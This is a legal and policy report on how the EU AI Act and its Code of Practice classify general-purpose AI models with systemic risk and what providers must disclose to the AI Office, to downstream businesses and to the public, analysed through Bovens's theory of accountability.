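# Public accountability for AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

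## Which AI models does EU law treat as carrying systemic risk?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and aims to promote AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains that the rules for these systems depend on their use: the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring or scoring exams. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must document its model, adopt a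 copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers. This report examines whether these companies have to answer to the public for that work or only to a regulator, which depends first on which models count as carrying systemic risk.

The AI Office supervises the providers. It is a function of the European Commission rather than an independent agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission, according to the definitions on the Commission's *Article 3* page. National authorities police many AI systems, but only the Commission can enforce the rules for models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Commission and can send it a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", about a model that the panel thinks belongs in the systemic-risk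 class.

The Act states the providers' duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 explains them in detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission as chairs led the drafting over nine months and took comments from companies and civil society. The chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter addresses only those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A signatory can therefore point to the Code when the AI Office asks how it meets the law, while a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

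The duties came into application in stages. The dates below are those in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
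| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates come from the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules would otherwise have applied in full by August 2027. The legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would apply the rules. They did not postpone any rules for general-purpose models, and they did not change the wording of Articles 51 and 52, which determine which models carry systemic risk.

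### What makes a risk systemic

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as carrying systemic risk. Article 3(63) of the Act requires such a model to show "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Nobody has a direct measure of generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are not conclusive, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times that amount. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but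 the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When 'unreleased AI models' enter the law's view"), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), calls this a structural gap, because a model can do damage during internal tests and it is debatable whether the duties apply to it at all. The gap is narrower for a model on its way to release, because its provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that the model will qualify, and signatories of the Code commit to assessing risk during development as well as afterwards. The criticism is stronger for a model that a company never means to release.

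Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk by several conditions. There must be a risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harm need not have happened, and a small chance of very grave harm can be enough.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Most of the legal difficulty is in interpreting the word "specific". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) considers three readings. Under the first, the category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older and weaker models can also contribute to risks such as cyberattacks. Under the second, the risk only has to arise from something that advanced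 models do, such as writing text, so almost everything would qualify, including ordinary errors and bias. Under the third, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its probability and severity, taken together, are markedly higher in them than in lesser models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a wider definition but conclude that the third reading is the law. It fits both the definition of risk in Article 3(2) and Recital 110, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, which says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

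Under the middle reading, a danger that is grave in absolute terms is not a systemic risk if it is about equally grave in last year's models and this year's. A model can also drop out of the class because a competitor released a stronger one, even though the older model has not become any safer.

A further condition is a significant impact on the Union market, either from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The word "market" is awkward here because a disinformation campaign before an election may do great harm but barely affect trade. Hacker and colleagues propose reading "market" broadly, as a space created by EU law that includes fundamental rights, though they admit that the wording does not settle the matter.

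Lastly, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the provider through the companies that build on its model to their customers. If hundreds of products use the same model, a flaw in it can appear in all of them.

For decades, bankers and their regulators have used "systemic risk" to mean the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others through the connections between them. The AI Act instead ties the term to the abilities of a single model, which Hacker and colleagues consider a conceptual error. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more generally that the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category rather than resolving it. That flexibility gives the Commission a good deal of discretion in applying the category.

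### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model carries systemic risk if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Because capabilities are hard to measure and providers often discover them late, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. That threshold is a hundred times the one in the Commission's rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models.

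Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Consider an imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

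6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would have crossed it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through its training. The true total would be higher, because Recital 111 also includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

Article 52 sets out the notification procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the full text. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so they usually know in advance, and under Recital 112 they are expected to notify the Commission before training ends. According to the recital, this is especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because safeguards are hard to add once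 anyone can download the model. The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, so it also applies to a company that reaches the frontier with an efficient method and fewer than 10²⁵ operations, although no simple measure would reveal that company's failure to notify.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class. If a provider never notifies, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. Article 52 gives a role in this process only to the provider, the Commission and the scientific panel, not to users, competitors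 or companies that build on the model.

The Commission must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation (or proxies such as cost, time and energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 adds the number of business and private users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Designation therefore takes account of a model's reach, unlike the compute presumption.

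Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this class to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure against attack. Signatories of the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. The list was a compromise between drafters who wanted to concentrate on catastrophe and those who wanted to give fundamental rights equal weight. It omits risks such as discrimination. Signatories must still consider these under the Code's broader categories, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies will do much about them in practice. The European Commission's later *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*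 (2026) describes the law more broadly than the Code does, listing threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks.

### Which models carry genuine systemic risk

A model can cross the compute threshold without meeting the definition, because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the day while the threshold is fixed. As training runs grow, more and more models of middling ability will cross the threshold.

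The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code's safety chapter, opens with a statement by the chapter's drafters. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Their examples of the models they had in mind were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were at the frontier in mid-2025. They said the threshold may have been right when it caught a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise or update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, look into capability-based thresholds, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's summary of the obligations describes the threshold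 as under review, but the Act as consolidated in late July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵.

The figure of 5 to 15 is a working assumption, not a count, but it follows from the definition if "most advanced" means what it appears to mean. The chairs also had a practical reason to care, because they had written demanding commitments for large companies at the frontier, which would be a poor fit for a small firm with a two-year-old design.

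The compute threshold is crude, but it has advantages. A provider can calculate whether a model will cross it before the model exists, whereas the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, according to Recital 111. A test that required proof of danger would often come too late. If the threshold covers too many models, providers at least have to explain why theirs are harmless. But the AI Office has to read those explanations, and if hundreds arrive, its staff will have less time for the few that deserve real scrutiny.

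A stricter reading of Article 51 would ease this problem. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk, as Article 3(65) defines it, to be classified. The wording of Article 51(1) counts against this reading because it classifies any model that meets the capability condition. But Article 52 supports it by letting a provider avoid classification if it shows that its model, despite its capabilities, presents no such risk. In practice, the two readings differ mostly in who has to prove whether the model presents a systemic risk.

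The opposite complaint is that the rules miss dangerous models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue this about ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. These are judgements, not laboratory results. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world danger.

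Even if the worry is sound, the Act seems not to reach ESM3, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3 handles proteins and no human language, and the Commission's guidelines use language as the main sign that a model is general. They exclude models of weather patterns or physical systems, and a protein model looks much like those. The Act itself is less clear. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data in the usual way. Annex XIII even mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that the legislators had such models in mind. The guidelines also accept that, in exceptional cases, a model may be general even if it fails their rule of thumb. The Commission could try to apply that exception to ESM3, but it would have to argue against the overall direction of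 its own guidelines.

Qureshi and colleagues overstate the training compute of the smallest ESM3. They put it at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model, but the rule used above gives 6.5 × 10²¹ for its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Their figure is far closer to the roughly 4.5 × 10²³ operations that the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would need for a single pass over the same data. Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion, because the smallest version, which anyone can download, then falls short of the general-purpose criterion not only on language but also on compute, by a factor of about fifteen.

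The chairs think the class will become too wide, and Qureshi and colleagues think it is too narrow. Both can be right, because compute and generality are imperfect proxies for danger that can capture models posing little danger and miss others posing more. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act should separate two questions it now treats as one: which models can cause systemic harm, and which of those should bear the duties of Article 55. A legislator may have good reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as sparing small firms or concentrating on the most likely sources of harm, but can do so without treating the others as safe. Under the current law, only the leading general-purpose models of a few companies carry systemic risk in the full sense of the definition, and only for dangers that they increase well beyond the level posed by their predecessors.

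### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to have a list of the models in the systemic-risk class published and to keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. It sets no deadline. Several searches in December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, found no such list on any official page. One may exist somewhere obscure, but it would be of little use to the public if it is this hard to find.

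The Commission evidently has a good idea of which models would be on a public list of those with systemic risk. In August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. To send those questions, the AI Office must have worked out which providers had such models. According to 虎嗅网, it did not publish the full list of recipients either.

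Trade secrets are a weak reason for not publishing the list. Article 52(6) requires little more than the models' names, and the name of a model already on sale is not secret. Confidentiality matters more for a model that a provider has notified to the Commission but not yet announced, and the Commission could leave such a model off the list until its release.

Without the list, a researcher or journalist can estimate a model's compute from its size and training data, if the provider discloses both, and can check whether the provider has signed the Code's safety chapter. Neither method shows whether the provider notified the Commission of the model or persuaded it that the model poses no systemic risk. A company that builds on the model cannot be sure that its supplier owes the duties of Article 55. If the Commission has overlooked a model, or excused one on poor grounds, there is no public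 record from which anyone could detect the mistake.

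## What is public accountability, and how does it serve the AI Act's purpose?

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which can be a parliament, court, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Accountability therefore involves more than information. If the Commission published its list of systemic-risk models, the public would know more, but no company would have to explain or justify its conduct as a result.

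Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to show whether an accountability relationship exists, because people had come to use the word for almost anything good about government. He included the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only handing over information. The consequences need not be fines. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still gets wrongs put right, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can also be a consequence.

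Transparency falls short of this definition because a company can publish a document that nobody examines. In *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, a longer version of the same work, Bovens (2006) notes that a published report leads to debate only if a journalist, interest group or lone activist notices it and prompts a body such as a parliamentary committee to act. Consultation also falls short, because the civil society groups that commented on drafts of the Code of Practice were advising on future rules, and no company had to justify its past conduct to them.

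The 2006 paper also says that accountability is public when the account is open to everyone and concerns a matter of public interest. Bovens was thinking mainly of governments, though he extended the idea to private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public money. AI providers don't fit that description neatly. The better reason to include them is that they make decisions about how much danger the public should live with, which legislatures and public authorities normally make. A signatory of the Code has to judge whether its model's risks are acceptable and defend that judgement to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report.

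### Who answers to whom

Debates about AI regulation often run together three relations: provider to AI Office, provider to public, and AI Office to public.

When a provider answers to the AI Office, the forum (the AI Office) has formal power over the actor (the provider). The AI Office can demand documents and answers, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives false ones. Bovens calls this vertical accountability.

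A provider's relation to the public is usually much looser. Companies may feel a moral duty to explain themselves, or fear bad publicity, but ordinary people cannot summon them to do so. Bovens doubts that such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the public often cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions.

When the AI Office answers to the public, the regulator becomes the actor, the party that has to justify how it used its information and powers. Bovens describes democracy as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to governments and officials, and accountability runs back the other way. For the AI Office, that chain passes through the Commission to the European Parliament. The Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, but that is far too drastic for a dispute about one model.

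A provider that reports to the AI Office may be right to call itself accountable, but reporting does not make it accountable to the public, who may learn nothing even if the provider answers fully to the AI Office. And even if the provider publishes a great deal, the AI Office may never explain why it let a model stay on the market.

### One published claim, step by step

A provider might release a model and publish a two-page statement reporting that it tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Suppose that in the test, volunteers with access to the model completed 32% of the planning tasks correctly, compared with 25% for volunteers who had only a search engine, and that the provider left these figures out of the statement.

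Bovens's definition requires an actor and a forum. The provider is the actor, but it has not addressed the statement to anyone in particular. In 2006 Bovens named the general public as a possible forum, though a "virtual" one, and he dropped the example from the same passage a year later. A specialist journalist or a biosecurity institute could act as the forum.

The actor must also be obliged to give its account. A provider is obliged if the law or the Code requires the statement. Pressure from customers or the press may create an informal obligation, but then the provider largely decides what to include and whether to publish anything the next year.

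Then the company has to explain and justify. The word "acceptable" only states a conclusion. To justify it, the company would have to disclose the seven-point difference, say how certain it is, and explain why seven points is tolerable when, say, fifteen would not be. The account must also cover the company's conduct in releasing the model, not just the safety of the product: who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether anyone inside the company objected.

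A virologist might write to ask how many volunteers took part and whether any had laboratory training, but the company can ignore the letter. The virologist can still publish a criticism, but without the results they would be judging the statement's wording more than the risk. The company might still face consequences if customers left or a politician took up the matter. Bovens accepts that different bodies may gather the facts, judge them and impose the penalty. The virologist's article could therefore lead the AI Office to ask the same questions in a form that the company cannot ignore.

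On its own, the statement meets little of Bovens's definition of accountability, and it is useful mainly because other people can act on it. If the company instead sends the claim to the AI Office with the full results, it meets the whole definition, because the AI Office can ask questions, judge the answers and start the process of imposing penalties. This accountability is still not public, because nobody outside the company and the AI Office sees the account, the questions or the verdict.

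### The Act's stated purpose

Under Article 1, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is meant to make the EU's internal market work better, encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and support innovation. It is also meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Democracy appears here as something to protect from AI's harmful effects. Article 1 does not mention accountability, or public scrutiny of AI companies as a way to achieve these aims.

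The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left this clause unchanged; in Article 1, it amended only a later item about support for smaller companies. The Omnibus's first recital restates the Act's aims without mentioning democracy or the rule of law, but a recital cannot override an article, so the omission has no legal effect on the Act's purpose.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's original *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) begin with broad ambitions, including a "need to build trust". *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists accountability as one of seven ethical principles for trustworthy AI. These principles are non-binding and come from guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019.

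The recitals on general-purpose models are more practical and do not use the word "trust". They mostly explain why particular recipients need information. Companies that build on a model need documentation to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties, and the AI Office can ask for technical documents. Reports of serious incidents go to the Commission and national authorities. "Accountability" occurs once, in Recital 114, as an example of the internal policies a company might use to manage risk. "Openness" means that a model's weights, architecture and usage information are public. Anyone can then study or reuse the model, but its developer does not have to justify releasing it.

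These recitals give a reason to inform people outside the industry and its regulators only when they discuss training data. Under Recital 107, the public summary of training content should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this summary as the only information that Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, requires companies to give the general public without being asked. A novelist might learn from the summary that a company used a database containing her books. It would not show her whether the model makes an attack on her city more likely, even though the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists biological weapons and events that could affect "an entire city" among the possible dangers.

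According to Recital 131, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, have to register in an EU database partly to increase "transparency towards the public". The legislators wanted most of the database to be free, searchable and easy to understand. They gave no comparable reason for publishing safety information about systemic-risk models.

How much this silence matters depends on what kind of law the Act is. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes it as a hybrid of product-safety regulation and fundamental-rights protection. People whose rights are at stake have a better claim to an explanation than people who buy a toaster, who rely on the authorities and never see the test file. Margoni and King emphasise rights, arguing that transparency takes on constitutional force when people need it to exercise rights such as access to an effective remedy.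 This argument is convincing for training data, because copyright holders can use the information to bring a claim. It is harder to extend to biological risk, because most people would struggle to name a right that the test results would help them exercise.

Mantelero (2025) adds that the legislators moved away from an approach centred on whether society finds AI acceptable. Anyone who claims that public accountability is central to the Act must therefore argue that the Act cannot achieve its aims without it, rather than rely on the text of the purpose clause.

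### The case for answering to the public

Many of the people at risk from a systemic-risk model have never used it or agreed to the company's terms, including those who would die if a terrorist planned an epidemic with its help. Hacker and colleagues include collective and possibly irreversible harm among the marks of systemic risk, and both features make it hard to defend leaving decisions about the risk to the company that profits from the model. People also bear risks from chemical plants and medicines, but they consent to these, loosely, through legislatures that ask regulators to set limits. The argument therefore shows that somebody must answer to the public for the risk, but that could be the AI Office. It applies most directly to the level of risk that a company treats as acceptable, because setting that level is a value judgement on which engineers have no special authority.

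The risk of irreversible harm also affects when a company should give its account, because a hearing after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, but that includes the decision to release a model, which the company can defend before anything goes wrong. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad verdict often change their plans.

Providers know far more about their models than anyone else. That is a good reason to give someone else access, though again this could be the regulator alone. Publication probably adds something, because it lets outsiders contribute knowledge that the provider and the AI Office lack. Users find abilities after release that testers missed, and a virologist may notice that a test skipped the hardest part of a process. Rival companies can learn too, since, as Bovens points out, public reviews show others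 in a similar position what people expect of them and what works.

A more direct reason for publicity is that the regulator may be weak. Under Article 1, the Commission has to promote the use of AI as well as protect people from it, and it depends on the companies for much of what it knows. A regulator in this position may come to favour the industry it supervises, even if nobody takes a bribe. Political scientists call this capture. The argument holds without proof that capture has happened, because outsiders cannot tell a diligent AI Office from a negligent one if every report, question and verdict is confidential. Hacker and colleagues cite several critics of the EU's systemic-risk rules, including Palumbo, who worries that the rules have a weaker democratic basis than those in finance, and others who fear that they give only an appearance of control.

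The Act's aim of trustworthy AI is another reason for public accountability. A company can win people's confidence through advertising even if its model does not deserve it. People who cannot examine a safety claim need to know that someone independent could, and would say so publicly if it were false. Bovens suggests that letting citizens question those in power can increase confidence in them, though he presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect. Disclosure may also reduce trust when the news is bad. It would still serve Article 1's protective aims, even if it slowed the uptake of AI that the article also promotes.

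### The case for relying on the regulator

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) that different readers need different information. It wanted the Code to focus on promoting innovation and the use of AI. The think tank accepted that model cards, which describe a model's training, test results and known limits, are useful to companies that build on the model. But it thought that requiring this much detail for the general public would not improve accountability or trust, and that most people lack the expertise to understand training data.

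A document can have an effect even if most people never read it. Bovens mentions school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands, who published their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Schools are an easier case than AI companies, because the inspectors used common measures that let anyone compare schools, whereas two AI companies may test for biological risk in different ways.

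Relying on the regulator is much easier to justify if the AI Office can see everything, has the staff to understand it and acts on what it finds. A confidential exchange can then be franker and more detailed than any public document. But if the exchange is entirely confidential, the public has only the AI Office's own word that it meets these conditions.

Publication can also be dangerous. In the imagined test, an attacker could learn where to use the model from a list of the tasks on which it helped most, and how to get round its safeguards from a description of how the testers did so. This danger is a decisive reason to withhold such details, but not to withhold the company's standard for acceptable risk or the names of the people who ran the tests. Companies also invoke trade secrets, which the law protects within limits.

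A subtler objection is that companies write cautiously for the public. Margoni and King warn of "defensive opacity" in training data summaries. The Commission's template leaves many choices to the provider and relies on narrative description, so a company can fill it in without giving outsiders anything they can verify. Safety documents could have the same problem. If one document serves both the public and the AI Office, a lawyer who deletes a tester's doubts from it hides them from both. Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on control can lead organisations to put procedures ahead of results.

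The company could write a candid report for the AI Office and a separate summary for the public, which would solve much of this problem. The AI Office could check the summary against the report. Margoni and King apply a similar principle to secrecy, arguing that the company should have to justify withholding information and that an authority should decide whether the reasons are good enough.

### What the public needs to see

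The best argument for publicity is that the regulator may be weak. The case for confidentiality assumes a competent regulator, but confidentiality prevents the public from checking whether it has one. The AI Office should therefore be at least as open as providers. The objections that disclosure is dangerous and that the public lacks expertise are sound for technical detail, but they are weak objections to publishing the reasons for a decision. Who should receive information therefore depends on what the information is.

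| Information | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The level of risk a provider accepts, and why | Everyone | It is a value judgement about risks that the public bears |
| Main test results, their uncertainty and who ran the tests | Everyone, without dangerous details | Outside experts can challenge the conclusion |
| Test questions, ways round safeguards and security arrangements | The AI Office and trusted evaluators | Attackers could use them |
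| What the AI Office asked, found and decided | Everyone, at the latest when an inquiry ends | The public can judge the regulator |

Test results are the hardest information to classify as public or confidential. Publishing the seven-point difference in the imagined test might encourage an attacker slightly by showing that the model helps, but it would also let outside experts ask whether the company's standard makes sense. They cannot do that if all they have is the word "acceptable". An overall figure with its margin of error would give critics much of what they need while giving attackers very little. If a company believes even this figure is too dangerous to publish, it should have to persuade the AI Office before leaving it out.

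## What must providers tell the regulator, and what must they tell the public?

Providers of systemic-risk models must tell the AI Office a lot about safety but the public very little. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice. Article 55 of the Act does not mention a safety report. Signatories commit to writing two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and the Model Report explains why it considers the risks of a particular model acceptable.

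### The Framework

Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes online, lists what a Framework must contain. The core of a Framework is the company's standard for acceptable risk. For each of the four risks that signatories must always assess, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a model might reach one tier if it gives a chemistry student useful advice about weapons, and a higher tier if it lets the student do what only a specialist could do before. The Framework also explains how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it would need at each tier.

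The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. This forecast may be the most useful part for judging whether the company is prepared, because it shows how much time the company thinks it has to build stronger safeguards. The remaining contents are procedural and include when during development the company runs quick tests, who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model.

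The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission of its first such model on Monday 7 June 2027 and releases the model on 6 September, it must approve the Framework by 5 July. Measure 1.4 then gives it five business days to send the AI Office the unredacted text, so the AI Office has the Framework by 12 July, eight weeks before release.

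At least once a year after release, the company must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether it has followed its own rules. This assessment records any breaches and the reasons for them, which may interest a regulator more than the Framework. But Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office apparently has to ask for the record of breaches. The Code's December 2024 draft would have required companies to send in their assessment of whether the Framework was adequate.

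### The Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what the Model Report must contain. The report begins with the model's architecture, training, capabilities and expected uses, including any use in building or testing other models. The company must also provide the principles it wants the model to follow and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

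Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify its decision to go ahead by arguing in detail that the risks are acceptable. It must state the safety margin it has allowed for error and identify foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside testers or governments influenced it. This comes close to what Bovens means by an account, because the company defends its own conduct as well as describing its product.

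Under Measure 7.3, the company provides all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. For each relevant test, it adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection matters because a company that chose its own examples could leave out the alarming ones. The company also describes its safeguards, their limits, its protection against theft and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

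Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside testers, or an explanation of why none took part. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks of AI more widely, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail throughout.

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, which is 6 September in the example. The company can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, by 27 September, as long as the company provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification for release and the wider developments but need not include the full test results, so people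 could use the model for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence behind the decision to release it.

According to a note in the December 2024 draft, the report is due at release and not earlier because providers worried that submitting it sooner might imply that they needed approval. That draft still encouraged providers to send the report two weeks before release, but the final Code does not. Unless the AI Office asks questions on its own initiative, it will usually judge a release only afterwards.

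The company must update the report if it has reason to believe the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to new tools or researchers have found better ways to test it. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions if the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

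Updates to both documents include a log of what changed and why. The AI Office can compare the two logs to see whether a company that came close to its own limit made the model safer or raised the limit.

### What businesses that build on the model receive

Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in July 2026, requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and separate information for businesses that build on the model. The Code combines both sets of information in a single form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data, and the use of energy and computing power. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk.

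The AI Office receives the form only on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* shows that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items that are strictly necessary for the authorities' work at the time. For systemic-risk models, Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter also requires the provider to keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk so that it can explain them if the AI Office asks.

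A firm that builds a medical chatbot on the model is entitled to the parts of the form meant for such businesses. It can ask for more if it needs the information to understand the model's abilities and limits or to meet its own legal duties, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer. The firm could reasonably ask how often the model invents drug doses. It would have a weak claim to the results of biological weapons tests, which have little to do with its product. The Code also gives it no right to the Framework or the Model Report.

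The patients who use the chatbot have no right to the form. The transparency chapter requires signatories to publish contact details so that the AI Office and other businesses know where to send requests. Beyond that, it only encourages signatories "to consider" making the documentation public, so a company can decide against publishing it and still comply with the chapter.

### What everyone can see

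The summary of training content is the only document that Articles 53 and 55 require providers to publish. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template. The duty applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers and companies that have not signed the Code.

The summary mainly serves copyright holders, but a safety researcher might also find it useful. If it showed that a company had trained its model on a large collection of virology papers, the researcher would have a reason to test the model's knowledge of viruses.

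The table shows how signatories with systemic-risk models must share each kind of information. "If necessary" refers to the condition in Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter.

| Information | AI Office | Business building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | Only what is public | Summary, if necessary |
| Breaches of the Framework | On request | No right to it | No right to it |
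| Reasons for accepting the risk | Full, in the Model Report | Only what is public | Not specified as part of the summary |
| Safety test results | All relevant results, methods and samples | What it needs to use the model properly | High-level description, if necessary |
| Safeguards | Full description and limits | What it needs to use the model properly | High-level description, if necessary |
| Architecture, training and energy use | On request | The parts meant for it | Voluntary |
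| Summary of training content | Published | Published | Published |

### When signatories must publish a safety summary

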